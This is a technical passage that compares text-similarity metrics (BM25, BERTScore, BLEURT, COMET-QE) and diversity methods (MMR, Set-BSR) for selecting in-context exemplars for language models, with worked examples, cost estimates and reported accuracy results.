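Encoding the pool in advance is important. Zhang and colleagues timed the original BERTScore program at about 192 pairs of texts per second on a 2017 graphics card. At that speed, running it afresh on each of the 44,000 exemplars in Gupta and colleagues' largest pools would take nearly four minutes per query.

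Search engineers have the same problem with ColBERT, and some of their solutions should carry over. *Col-Bandit* (2026) scores documents on a few query tokens at a time and drops those that look unable to reach the top k. In *LEMUR*, Jääsaari, Hyvönen and Roos (2026) train a small neural network that turns the problem into a search over single embeddings. They report that this is about ten times faster than earlier methods for token-level search.

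In *GistScore*, Gupta, Rosenbaum and Elenberg (2023) keep the recall formula but apply it to far fewer tokens. They train a model to produce a task's output from a few "gist" tokens, without direct access to the input, so those tokens have to encode the information the task requires. Comparing exemplars by their gist tokens alone is thousands of times faster than using BERTScore. Most of their results use one gist token per text, which reduces the formula to cosine similarity. The benefit in those results must therefore come from the training rather than from token-by-token matching.

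Zhang and colleagues' program also cuts off any text beyond 510 tokens, the most that BERT and RoBERTa can handle, according to the program's PyPI page, *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*. If an exemplar is a long passage followed by a question, the question may be cut.

### Scores in a narrow range

BERTScore values bunch near the top of the cosine scale. With RoBERTa, good and bad examples get very similar scores even when the ranking is correct, according to its PyPI page. The invented similarities in the aspirin table are much more spread out than real ones would be.

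Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version that replaces each score s with (s − b) / (1 − b), where the baseline b is the average score of a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences. Rescaling lowered the F1 of one German-to-English translation system from 0.943 to 0.664. These figures imply a baseline of about 0.83, which is what two unrelated English sentences would typically score before rescaling.

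Rescaling does not change the order of the exemplars, so it does not affect which ones are in the top k. It matters when exemplars are selected by a cut-off score. Without rescaling, nearly every exemplar would pass a cut-off of 0.8 with this encoder.

### How much the encoder matters

BERTScore is a family of metrics, one for each combination of encoder and layer. Its PyPI page lists about 130 supported encoders and recommends a large version of DeBERTa over the default, RoBERTa-large. A newer program, modern-bert-score, uses ModernBERT by default (*Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*). A BERTScore of 0.9 may therefore mean different things in different papers.

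The best layer is often somewhere in the middle. When Zhang and colleagues compared layers by their agreement with human ratings of translations, the best was the 17th of 24 for RoBERTa-large and the 7th of 24 for another encoder, XLNet-large. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on French speech transcripts and found that the best layer was hard to predict, and that the last layer was best for several models. Size was not decisive either, since an encoder from the CamemBERT family, trained further on whole sentences, did about as well as an embedding model with 8 billion parameters.

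All of that evidence is about grading. The encoder seems to matter less for selecting exemplars, at least in semantic parsing. Gupta and colleagues tried the original small BERT and two sizes of DeBERTa, and changing the encoder shifted each answering model's average accuracy by at most 1.1 points. With StarCoder, the small BERT did best (55.3, against 54.5 and 54.8).

### Only what the text states

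BERTScore takes some account of word order, which BM25 ignores. Zhang and colleagues tested how well it separates pairs of questions with the same meaning from pairs with different meanings. Their measure is the chance that a same-meaning pair outscores a different-meaning pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ordinary pairs from the website Quora, BERTScore's recall reached 0.744 and BLEU reached 0.707. On pairs made by swapping words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", BLEU fell to 0.527 and recall fell to 0.685, which means recall still ranked the pairs wrongly almost a third of the time.

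BERTScore also has trouble with small factual differences. One translation in the BERTScore paper's data put an event on Tuesday night instead of Monday night. BERTScore ranked it 135th in similarity out of 560 translations, while human raters ranked it 413th. This is a serious error in grading, but it may be harmless or even useful in selecting exemplars, since a request to book a meeting on Tuesday is a good exemplar for one about Monday. It would be a drawback where the detail determines the answer, such as when the exemplar and the new question name painkillers with different risks.

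A harder limit is that the metric can match only what the texts state. Gupta and colleagues give an example from QNLI, a dataset where the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. The sentence gave the years in which Telenet was founded and began operating, but the question was what Telenet was, so the correct label was "No". BERTScore-Recall's top four exemplars each had a sentence about the launch or opening of something, followed by a question about what it was, and all four were labeled "Yes". They closely matched the query's wording and subject, but the correct label depended on information missing from the query, which had no token for BERTScore-Recall to match.

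The example shouldn't be taken as typical, because Codex got 88.7% of QNLI right with exemplars chosen this way. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* argues that BERTScore, like other similarity rankings, doesn't account for the knowledge the answering model already has.

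## BLEURT: picking exemplars with a metric trained on human ratings

BERTScore uses a trained encoder, but it turns the embeddings into a score with a hand-written rule that matches each word and then averages the results. BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) learns this step from data too. It is a neural network trained to predict how a person would rate a candidate sentence, given a reference sentence.

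### How the training works

The ratings came from WMT, an annual machine translation competition in which people rate the output of translation systems. Each record contains a reference translation, a system's translation and a rating. Only 5,360 records were available to train on for the 2017 test, far too few for a network to learn English from scratch, so Sellam and colleagues started from BERT and trained it further in two stages.

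For the first stage of training, BLEURT's developers made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages. They made some by blanking out words and having BERT fill the gaps, and others by machine-translating passages into another language and back, which tends to produce a paraphrase with a few mistakes. They also deleted random words from about 30% of the results.

Nobody rated these pairs. Instead, the network learned to predict nine signals that a program can compute for each pair:

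- the scores from BLEU, ROUGE (another measure of word overlap) and BERTScore, which make three signals;
- how probable each text is as a back-translation of the other, once through French and once through German, which makes four;
- whether the original entails the altered version, contradicts it or does neither, according to a separate classifier;
- whether the alteration came from back-translation or from filling gaps.

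The second stage used the human ratings. BERT reads the reference and the candidate as one input and produces a single embedding v for the pair. A final layer turns it into a predicted rating:

ŷ = W · v + b

Training adjusts W, b and all of BERT's own weights to make the mean squared error as small as possible:

(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is the human rating of pair i and N is the number of pairs. If people rated a translation 0.8 and the network predicts 0.5, the pair adds 0.09 to the sum, and an error twice as large would add four times as much.

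On the 2017 ratings, BLEURT's agreement with people, measured as Kendall's tau times 100, was 62.5, compared with 58.0 for BERTScore and 32.4 for BLEU. A score of 100 means that the metric ranks translations exactly as people do, and 0 means no relation. On the 2019 ratings, BLEURT's lead over BERTScore was smaller, 33.8 to 32.0.

Without the artificial data, the 2017 figure drops to 59.8. The artificial data mattered much more when the translations used for training were unlike those in the test. Sellam and colleagues tested this by training on mostly poor translations and testing on mostly good ones. As they widened the gap, the version trained without artificial data soon did worse than BLEU, while the full version did worse than BLEU only in the most extreme split. This is somewhat encouraging for exemplar selection, where the pairs of texts are also unlike the rated translations.

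They also tried each signal separately. Learning to predict BERTScore, entailment or back-translation improved the final metric, while learning to predict BLEU or ROUGE made it slightly worse. Because BLEURT was trained partly to predict BERTScore, the two probably pick some of the same exemplars.

### The BLEURT-20 version

"BLEURT" is the name of several models whose scores are not comparable with one another. Since October 2021, Google Research has recommended BLEURT-20, which is based on work by Pu, Chung and colleagues in *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (2021). BLEURT-20 has 579 million parameters and is built on RemBERT, a larger relative of BERT that covers over 100 languages.

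According to *BLEURT Checkpoints*, Google's list of released versions, BLEURT was trained on about 430,000 rated pairs from 2015 to 2019 and about 160,000 artificial ones. Some artificial pairs were "perfect", with the candidate an exact copy of the reference, and others were "catastrophic", with random words. Scores usually fall between 0 for random output and 1 for a perfect match, but they can land slightly outside that range.

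### One model run for every pair

BLEURT processes the query and the exemplar together, so it has no separate exemplar embeddings to compute in advance, whereas cosine similarity and BERTScore do. Each new query requires a full run of the model for every candidate.

Scoring 1,000 queries against a pool of 10,000 exemplars takes 10 million BLEURT runs. If BM25 first narrows the pool to 100 candidates per query, that falls to 100,000. The table applies the speeds in *BLEURT Checkpoints* to both cases. It includes three smaller versions, which Google trained to imitate the large one. Agreement is measured against human ratings of translations into English, this time on a scale where 1 is perfect.

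| Version | Agreement | 10 million pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 0.228 | 26 days | 6.3 hours |
| 12 layers | 0.219 | 8.3 days | 2 hours |
| 6 layers | 0.211 | 2.8 days | 40 minutes |
| 3 layers | 0.191 | 1.4 days | 20 minutes |

These times are for one graphics processor without optimisation. Grouping texts of similar length usually makes BLEURT 2 to 10 times faster, and newer hardware would help further. With that grouping, Pu and colleagues scored 86 pairs per second using a 12-layer model. At that rate, 10 million pairs would take 32 hours. This may be acceptable for a one-off experiment, but a user would have to wait nearly two minutes for BLEURT to score the pool before getting an answer.

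A large language model can also score pairs, but it costs more. *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (2022) estimated that comparing 500 queries with 500 exemplars through GPT-3 would cost $500 at the prices of the time, or $20,000 for 10 million pairs. BERTScore picked better exemplars than the language model did for GSM, a set of school maths problems, but worse ones for the other two tasks.

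Two-stage selection is common in translation, as in *SCOI*, but BLEURT can only re-rank what the first stage finds. In the pool of 10,000 health questions, a BM25 shortlist would leave out question B, which shares no words with the aspirin query. A shortlist based on embedding similarity should avoid this.

### Same meaning or same method

According to Google Research, the people who rated translations for WMT had to say whether the output "adequately expresses the meaning of the reference". But an exemplar doesn't need to express the query's meaning to be useful, since a different question can still show the model how to find the answer.

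Take the query "A tap fills a 40-litre tank in 8 minutes. How many litres is that per minute?" and two candidates:

- "A tap fills a 40-litre tank in 8 minutes. How long would three tanks take?"
- "A typist copies 300 words in 5 minutes. How many words is that per minute?"

The typist question requires the same division as the query, while the one about three tanks requires multiplication. But the typist question would be a very poor translation of the query, so BLEURT would probably rank it below the tank question. BM25 and BERTScore might well produce the same wrong ranking, since the tank question repeats so much of the query's wording.

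BLEURT is more likely to differ from BM25 and BERTScore on question C, which asks about aspirin with ibuprofen. The other two metrics give C credit for every word it shares with the query. But a translator who wrote "ibuprofen" for "wine" would have made a serious error, so a metric trained on ratings of translations may give C a much lower score. Yet C and its answer are a good example of how to handle a question about combining a drug with something else.

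This is reasoning from the training data, and nobody appears to have measured how often it happens. There are a few similar concerns:

- The training pairs were mostly attempts to say the same thing. Two questions on different subjects are outside that range, so BLEURT's ranking of them may be fairly arbitrary.
- BLEURT-20 learned that an exact copy deserves the top score. In a pool with many near-duplicates, it could fill the prompt with rewordings of one question.
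- Google Research notes that the raters' answers also tended to follow how fluent the text was. A relevant exemplar with clumsy wording or typing errors may therefore score too low.
- BLEURT-20 accepts 512 tokens for the two texts combined and cuts off the rest, so a long query leaves little room for the exemplar.

### Which text goes first

BLEURT takes a reference text and a candidate text, and swapping them can change the score. Mu (2022), in *Similarity between Units of Natural Language*, therefore classes it as a measure that gives each pair of texts two scores, one for each direction.

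BERTScore's recall also depends on direction, but predictably, because swapping the texts turns recall into precision. No formula shows what the swap does to a BLEURT score. Suppose an exemplar is the question "Is it safe to take aspirin with wine if I have liver disease?" and it contains a detail that the query lacks. That detail is an addition if the exemplar is the candidate, and an omission from the query if the exemplar is the reference. Raters may have treated additions and omissions differently, and BLEURT would have learned to do the same.

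The natural choice is to use the query as the reference and the exemplar as the candidate, as Gupta and colleagues do with BERTScore-Recall. Averaging the scores from both directions could also work, but it doubles the computation. Either way, a paper that selects exemplars with BLEURT should state which text is the reference and which version of BLEURT it uses.

### BLEURT, BERTScore and BM25 side by side

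At least one paper directly compares the three as selectors. *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering* (Amplayo, Webster and colleagues, 2022) does so in a side experiment with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The task, ASQA, consists of ambiguous questions such as "Who directed Scarface?", which could refer to the 1932 or the 1983 film. A good answer is a short passage that covers both.

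The pool held 100 exemplars, 20 for each of five kinds of ambiguity. Each prompt contained five exemplars, with the most similar one last. Each exemplar had a short list of the possible readings, with the answer to each, between its question and its answer. PaLM had to write such a list before its own answer.

Amplayo and colleagues graded the answers in two ways. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the wording of a human-written answer. For Disambig-F1, a separate model answers each specific question ("Who directed the 1932 film Scarface?") using only PaLM's passage, and the score measures how well its answers match the correct ones. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two.

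| Selection | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 34.5 | 25.3 | 29.6 |
| BLEURT | 34.6 | 25.1 | 29.5 |
| BM25 | 34.6 | 24.4 | 29.0 |
| No dynamic selection | 32.5 | 25.1 | 28.6 |

Amplayo and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric made no significant difference, though the two neural metrics scored slightly higher than BM25. BLEURT scored no higher than BERTScore overall, so these results don't justify its extra computation.

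On Disambig-F1, which measures correctness more directly than ROUGE-L, BLEURT only matched the prompt without dynamic selection, and BM25 did worse. Selecting by similarity improved only ROUGE-L. Answers also grew from an average of 40 words without dynamic selection to 65 with BLEURT, so some of the gain may have come from being closer in length to the human-written answers.

The result is also mild evidence against the worry about paraphrases. The exemplars had to demonstrate a way of handling ambiguity, not a particular fact, and BLEURT still did about as well as BERTScore. But the test was easy in this respect, because Amplayo and colleagues had picked all 100 exemplars by hand as clear cases of ambiguity, and a pool that small is unlikely to contain many near-copies of a query. A pool of thousands of maths problems, many with the same story but a different question, would be a harder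 test.

### COMET-QE, a similar metric, in translation

There is more detailed evidence about a related metric, COMET-QE. Like BLEURT, it is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, but it compares a translation with the original sentence rather than with a reference. *CTQScorer* (Kumar, Puduppully and colleagues, 2023) used it to choose exemplars for translation between English and six other languages. The paper mentions BLEURT as another option but does not test it.

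For each sentence to be translated, Kumar and colleagues retrieved 100 candidates with BM25 and kept the four that scored best on a second metric. For that metric, they tried both COMET-QE and the cosine similarity of embeddings from LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder. Each metric compared the query either with the exemplar's input, in the same language, or with its output, in the other language. They used BLOOM and XGLM, with about 7 billion parameters each.

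They also trained a small network to combine these scores with other features, such as the exemplar's length and how predictable its text was to the language model. For training data, they had the language model translate 997 sentences with known translations, trying 100 candidate exemplars for each sentence, one at a time. They graded the results with COMET, the version of the metric that does use a reference, and trained the network to predict that grade. They then put the four candidates with the highest predicted grades in the prompt.

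The table shows averages over the languages. The COMET average for translation out of English leaves out Gujarati, for which COMET seemed unreliable.

| Selection | COMET, into English | COMET, out of English | BLEU, into English | BLEU, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.03 | 32.05 | 25.38 | 15.18 |
| BM25 | 50.21 | 33.27 | 25.73 | 15.69 |
| LaBSE, exemplar's input | 51.08 | 33.55 | 25.86 | 15.78 |
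| LaBSE, exemplar's output | 50.74 | 35.49 | 25.65 | 15.89 |
| COMET-QE, exemplar's input | 50.95 | 35.48 | 25.45 | 15.70 |
| COMET-QE, exemplar's output | 52.40 | 37.67 | 25.83 | 15.48 |
| Combined network | 53.62 | 36.62 | 26.60 | 15.86 |

The combined network beat BM25 by about 3.4 COMET points in each direction (the paper's abstract gives the gain as "over 2.5"). COMET-QE did best when it compared the query with the exemplar's output, and it beat the combined network when translating out of English.

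COMET-QE was trained on sentences paired with their translations in another language, so comparing the query with the exemplar's output matches its training more closely than comparing two sentences in the same language. With same-language comparisons, its advantage over LaBSE disappeared for translation into English. This fits the idea that a learned metric selects best when the two texts resemble its training pairs. In most tasks, BLEURT can't be given such a pair, because two different questions are not a reference and its translation.

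However, these gains were measured with COMET, which is closely related to COMET-QE, the metric used to pick the exemplars. In BLEU, COMET-QE leads BM25 by only 0.1 points into English and trails it by 0.2 out of English. The combined network still leads by 0.9 into English, but by only 0.2 out of English. BLEU is the cruder measure of quality, so the COMET gains may be partly real, but they are weak evidence that BLEURT would choose better exemplars than BM25.

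## How the metrics pick different sets of exemplars

The table compares the three metrics on the aspirin question. Only the BM25 row comes from a calculation. The BERTScore and BLEURT rows are expectations based on how those metrics work, and the real models might give different results.

| Metric | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | C (ibuprofen) | A (ladder) | D (wine and fish) | B (painkillers) | Calculated |
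| BERTScore-Recall | C | B | A | D | Expected |
| BLEURT | B | C | A or D | A or D | Expected |

BERTScore-Recall should rank C first because every query word except "wine" has a near-exact match in C. B should come next if rare words count more than common ones. BLEURT may score B above C because C mentions a drug instead of wine, but the BLEURT row is the least certain.

### Measuring the disagreement

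The simplest measure of overlap is the share of exemplars that two sets have in common. At k = 2, BM25 picks C and A while BERTScore-Recall should pick C and B, so the overlap is 1/2, or 50%. Some papers instead use Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of shared exemplars by the number of distinct exemplars across the two sets. Here that is 1/3, or 33%. In general, two sets of k exemplars that share m have a simple overlap of m/k and a Jaccard overlap of m/(2k − m).

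Two random sets of k exemplars from a pool of n have an average simple overlap of k/n, which is also 50% when choosing two exemplars from four. So BM25 and BERTScore-Recall agree no more here than two random draws would. In the experiment by Amplayo and colleagues, with five exemplars from a pool of 100, chance overlap would be only 5%.

Search research gives some idea of how much the results of different retrieval methods overlap in a large collection. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compared BM25 with a neural retriever that embeds questions and Wikipedia passages. On five question sets, the Jaccard overlap of their top 20 results was between 4.5% and 9.2%, or about two or three shared passages. Adding the two scores worked better than using either alone. On Natural Questions, the top 20 contained an answer for 82.7% of questions with the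 combined score, 79.5% with the neural retriever and 62.9% with BM25. Exemplar pools are usually much smaller than Wikipedia, so the overlap between selectors is probably higher.

Overlap also counts two rewordings of the same question as different exemplars. An alternative is to measure what the chosen sets contain, as Sia and Duh (2023) did for translation in *In-context Learning as Maintaining Coherency*. They picked five exemplars for each sentence to be translated from about 26,000 lines of TED talks, then measured how much of the sentence's wording the exemplars covered and how far the exemplars were from it in embedding space.

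| Selection | Word coverage | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 1.35 |
| Nearest embeddings | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| BM25 | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| BM25 with a rule for covering more words | 0.80 | 1.25 |

Each method did well on the property it selects for and only partly achieved the other. BM25's exemplars covered three quarters of the words but were not much closer in embedding space than random ones.

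### Length changes too

The choice of metric may also affect how long the selected exemplars are. BERTScore-Recall tends to favour long ones because it doesn't penalise extra words, while BERTScore-Precision favours short ones. With BM25, the effect of length depends on the length-normalisation parameter b.

Sia and Duh found that similarity methods picked longer sentences on average when choosing among earlier sentences of the same talk. With no limit on length, these methods beat a baseline that used the sentences just before the one being translated. When Sia and Duh gave every method the same number of words as the baseline, the methods' scores came within 0.1 to 0.5 BLEU of the baseline's. They suggest that most of the benefit came from length rather than similarity.

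Exemplar length affected translation quality in a test of one small model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, translating from English to French. Random TED exemplars of 5 to 10 words gave a BLEU of 22.3 on TED sentences, compared with 23.6 when their length was unrestricted. This result may not hold for other models or tasks. Still, a fair comparison of two metrics should report the total number of exemplar words as well as k, or give both metrics the same total number of words.

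### The mix of labels

In classification tasks, the mix of labels among the exemplars can influence the model's predictions. *BiasICL* (2025) calls a model's sensitivity to how often a label appears "majority label bias" and cites work suggesting that newer models may be less prone to it.

Choosing exemplars by similarity can produce prompts in which every exemplar has the same label. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) picked exemplars by cosine similarity and counted how often this happened. On AG News, where the task is to name an article's topic, it happened for 49% of queries with 10 exemplars (k = 10) and 24% with 30. On SST-2, where the task is to label film-review sentences as positive or negative, the figures were 26% and 6%. Ten exemplars drawn at random from several equally common topics would almost never all have the same label.

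When all ten exemplars had the same label, GPT-4o-mini gave that label 99.4% of the time on AG News and 87% of the time on SST-2. Whether this hurts accuracy depends on how often the neighbours' labels are right. A majority vote of the ten neighbours' labels was right for 88% of AG News queries, so a prompt with only one label is usually a good hint. On SST-2 the vote was right only 72% of the time, while the model scored 92%, so following the neighbours more closely would have lowered its accuracy. *Learn to Select* (2025) takes the most similar candidates and then chooses among them partly by label distribution.

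Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at PsyDefDetect*, describe a system that sorts remarks from emotional-support conversations into nine levels of psychological defence, such as denial. The most common level, "highly adaptive", made up 51.9% of the training data, and the models tended to predict it too often. Semantic retrieval drew 42–46% of its exemplars from this level, and TF-IDF with a diversity rule drew 38%.

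Galat and Rizoiu argue that semantic retrieval groups remarks with similar emotional content, while TF-IDF doesn't recognise that content and so returns a more varied set. This explanation is plausible, but the diversity rule may account for some of the difference. Both methods drew fewer exemplars from the majority class than random choice would on average, so semantic retrieval did not overrepresent that class in the prompt.

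Another reported side effect of selecting by similarity is that it readily finds exemplars from the same conversation as the query. Validation accuracy was 65% when those exemplars were excluded and 97.7% when they were allowed. Any comparison of selection metrics needs a check for this kind of leak, since the metric best at finding near-copies would look like the best selector.

### Exemplars that repeat each other

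Ranking exemplars one by one can fill the prompt with near-duplicates. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with the request "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow", which the model must turn into a calendar command. The nearest neighbours are "Add a meeting with Jim tomorrow" and "Add an appointment with Jim for tomorrow", but neither shows how to find someone's manager. The model then put the word "manager" into the command as part of an attendee's name.

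A better set keeps one of the Jim exemplars and adds a request for a meeting with Doug and his boss. The Doug request is less similar to the query because it has a different name and date and extra details. But its output contains the function FindManager, which the model needed in an exemplar. With this set, the model generated the correct command.

The problem also occurs in prompts from the experiments. For a meeting with "Elli and her manager's boss", cosine similarity picked four requests for meetings with Elli tomorrow, none involving a manager. For "Vegan desert options", three of its four picks were requests for vegan recipes in slightly different words.

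Increasing k may not help if the pool has many near-copies, because the extra exemplars may also be near-copies. Repetition isn't always harmful, though. *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset* (Li, Chaudhary and Bhaskara, 2026) suggests that many maths problems in its tests follow a few templates, so the nearest neighbour may already show the whole method.

### Maximal marginal relevance

One remedy is to penalise a candidate for resembling exemplars already in the set. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998 for search results and summaries, picks exemplars one at a time. At each step it takes the remaining candidate xⱼ with the highest value of

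λ · s(x, xⱼ) − (1 − λ) · maxᵢ s(xⱼ, xᵢ)

The first term is the candidate's similarity to the query x, and the second is its similarity to the closest exemplar xᵢ chosen so far. The user sets λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the penalty disappears and MMR becomes an ordinary top-k ranking.

Suppose the aspirin pool also contains C2, which rewords C as "Can I safely take aspirin and ibuprofen?", and MMR has already picked C. The similarities are invented.

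| Candidate | Similarity to query | Similarity to C | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 (rewording of C) | 0.78 | 0.96 | **0.61** | −0.09 | −0.61 |
| B (painkillers) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 | **0.10** | −0.26 |
| D (wine and fish) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.05 | **−0.16** |

With λ = 0.9, the penalty is too weak to stop MMR from picking the rewording. With λ = 0.5, MMR picks B. With λ = 0.2, it picks the question about fish, mainly because that question is unlike C. *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* used BERTScore as the similarity measure and found that λ = 0.5 or 0.6 worked best on its three reasoning tasks.

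MMR works with any of the metrics, though not equally well. BM25 scores have no fixed maximum and tend to grow with the length of the text used as the query, so a user would first need to put MMR's two terms on a common scale. BLEURT is slow to use with MMR. Picking eight exemplars from a pool of 10,000 takes about 80,000 comparisons, because after each pick MMR compares the new exemplar with all the remaining candidates. At the 86 pairs per second that Pu and colleagues reported for a 12-layer version, this would take more than 15 minutes per query. Scoring all the pairs within the pool in advance would avoid the wait, but it would require about 50 million comparisons, or twice that if BLEURT scores both directions.

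A more basic weakness is that MMR rewards any difference from the chosen exemplars, whether or not it matters to the query. In an SST-2 example from Li, Chaudhary and Bhaskara, the query describes a film as a "fairly by-the-books" mix of action, romance and comedy. The five nearest neighbours all mention romance and comedy, and four of them are positive. MMR kept the top one and replaced the rest with reviews about other things, such as a film that was worse than the book. This also reversed the mix of labels, making four of the five exemplars negative. The model wrongly answered "negative" with both sets.

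Their own method, Residual Explanation Search, looks for exemplars that cover what earlier picks missed. After each pick, it subtracts from the query's embedding the part that the chosen exemplar accounts for, then searches for the exemplar closest to what remains. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) applies a similar idea to words, giving priority to exemplars with relevant words that earlier picks did not contain.

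### Set-BSR

Gupta and colleagues do this with word matches in context. Their method, Set-BSR, extends BERTScore-Recall from one exemplar to a set:

Coverage(x, Z) = Σₜ max_{z ∈ Z} c(t, z)

Here Z is the set of chosen exemplars, t runs over the tokens of the query, and c(t, z) is the highest cosine similarity between t and any token of exemplar z. Each query token therefore needs a good match in only one exemplar, so adding a second copy of an exemplar does not raise the score.

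Checking every possible set is out of the question, since there are about 3.5 × 10³² ways to choose 8 exemplars from a pool of 44,000. Set-BSR builds the set greedily:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Add the exemplar that raises coverage the most.
3. Repeat step 2 until the prompt has k exemplars.
4. If no exemplar raises coverage any further, keep those already chosen but start counting coverage from zero again.

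The next table applies this to the aspirin pool, again with invented similarities for the query's four main words. The figures for A and B match those in the BERTScore section.

| Exemplar | safe | take | aspirin | wine | Coverage alone | Gain after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (ibuprofen) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 3.25 | – |
| C2 (rewording of C) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 3.20 | 0 |
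| B (painkillers) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| A (ladder) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0 |
| D (wine and fish) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 0.50 |

Set-BSR picks C first and then, as intended, skips C2, which has the second-highest individual score but adds nothing to C. "Wine" is now the only word without a good match, and D matches it slightly better than B does. Set-BSR therefore picks D, the question about wine and fish, although it has the lowest individual score in the pool. R-BM25, the re-ranking method for translation, made the same choice for the same reason.

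At k = 3, no exemplar can improve on C and D together, so the method resets the count and picks C2, the rewording it had skipped earlier. It picks B only at k = 4. The reset is probably less common with real embeddings, since some exemplar in a large pool will usually raise some token's match by a tiny amount.

### Why the greedy choice carries a guarantee

The coverage formula is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. Adding an exemplar to a small set raises coverage at least as much as adding it to a larger set that includes the small one. For a single query token, a new exemplar helps only if its match is better than the best one so far, and it adds the difference. The larger set's best match is at least as high, so the difference is the same or smaller. Since this holds for each token, it also holds for the sum over tokens.

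The greedy set reaches at least 63% of the coverage of the best possible set of k exemplars, provided that the similarities are not negative. At any step, adding all k exemplars from the best set would close the whole gap in coverage between the two sets. Because of diminishing returns, one of those exemplars must close at least 1/k of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After k steps, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

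The guarantee of reaching 63% of the maximum coverage is weak for BERTScore, because even unrelated sentences can have a score of about 0.83, so almost any exemplar would reach 63% by itself. The guarantee also applies only to coverage, not to whether the exemplars help the model answer correctly.

Gupta and colleagues show a case where covering more did not help. The query asks for the total inner volume of three boxes with walls one inch thick. With two exemplars per prompt, cosine similarity, BERTScore-Recall and Set-BSR all picked a problem about the inner volume of a single thick-walled box. They differed on the other exemplar:

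- Cosine similarity added another problem about the volume of one box.
- BERTScore-Recall added a problem about the area of a window with eight identical panes.
- Set-BSR added a problem about the total length of three sticks.

Only the BERTScore-Recall set led Codex to the right answer. The sticks problem covers the words "three" and "total", but it requires quite different reasoning because the sticks vary in length. The window problem requires multiplying the size of one pane by the number of panes, which is closer to what the boxes problem requires. This is one example chosen to illustrate a failure, but Set-BSR raised accuracy overall on semantic parsing.

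The same extension can also be applied to cosine similarity and BM25. With those two metrics, the chosen sets contained fewer of the query's phrases than an ordinary top-k ranking did, while Set-BSR's sets contained more. A likely reason is that a single word counts as covered wherever it appears, while a contextual embedding also carries some information about the surrounding words. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* relies less on wording and selects exemplars to cover the topics that a query requires.

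### The ranking also sets the order

Most studies order exemplars in the prompt by score, so changing the metric usually changes the order too. In the aspirin example at k = 2, BERTScore-Recall and BLEURT should both choose B and C, an overlap of 100%, but they rank them in opposite orders. Using the same ordering rule for both metrics, such as "most similar last", doesn't remove the difference, because each metric gives its highest score to a different exemplar.

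Gupta and colleagues put the most similar exemplar last, while Sia and Duh put it first, as do Li, Chaudhary and Bhaskara. With MMR and Set-BSR, one can either keep the exemplars in the order they were picked or sort the finished set by individual score. Gupta and colleagues sorted by score, but found that this was necessary only for the smaller models and sometimes hurt the larger ones. They think larger models are better at combining information from different exemplars, wherever these appear in the prompt.

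Testing each set of exemplars in several random orders and averaging the results separates the effect of content from that of order. *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* did this with five orders. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, average accuracy was 74.1% with random exemplars, 75.4% with the nearest by BERTScore and 77.8% with MMR, so the choice of exemplars mattered regardless of order. Keeping one set fixed and arranging it by each metric's ranking in turn would show how much of a metric's advantage comes from order alone.

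## How the choice of metric changes accuracy

The metrics can pick quite different exemplars from the same pool, but the model may still give the same answers. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy with 15 datasets and seven models, from GPT-Neo-2.7B to Codex and GPT-3.5-Turbo, usually with eight exemplars per prompt. All seven models date from 2023 or earlier, so the sizes of the gains are mostly of historical interest. The comparison is still useful because it tests random choice, cosine similarity, BM25 and BERTScore-Recall in the same way. It doesn't include BLEURT, for which the main direct evidence is still the small PaLM experiment by Amplayo and colleagues.

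### Turning sentences into commands

The differences were largest in semantic parsing. The table shows Codex's average accuracy over all twelve splits, the ordinary ones, and the compositional ones, which combine parts that never appear together in the pool.

| Selection | All splits | Ordinary | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.7 | 24.6 | 16.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 53.4 | 65.6 | 41.1 |
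| BM25 | 60.9 | 68.9 | 52.8 |
| BERTScore-Recall | 61.2 | 71.5 | 50.9 |
| Set-BSR | 70.3 | 74.4 | 66.2 |

Choosing exemplars by any of the metrics here gives far higher accuracy than choosing them at random. BM25 beats cosine similarity by 7.5 points, and BERTScore-Recall improves on BM25 by only 0.3. Set-BSR, which chooses exemplars for what they cover together, adds another 9.1 points.

BM25's lead over BERTScore-Recall on the compositional splits comes from two of the six. BM25 scored 30.1 against 22.4 on the harder split of Overnight, and 62.1 against 53.0 on a split of geography questions whose test sequences are longer than any in the pool. BERTScore-Recall was slightly ahead on the other four. BM25's lead also seems specific to Codex, since BERTScore-Recall beat BM25 on the compositional splits by 1.3 to 2.9 points with each of the other six models.

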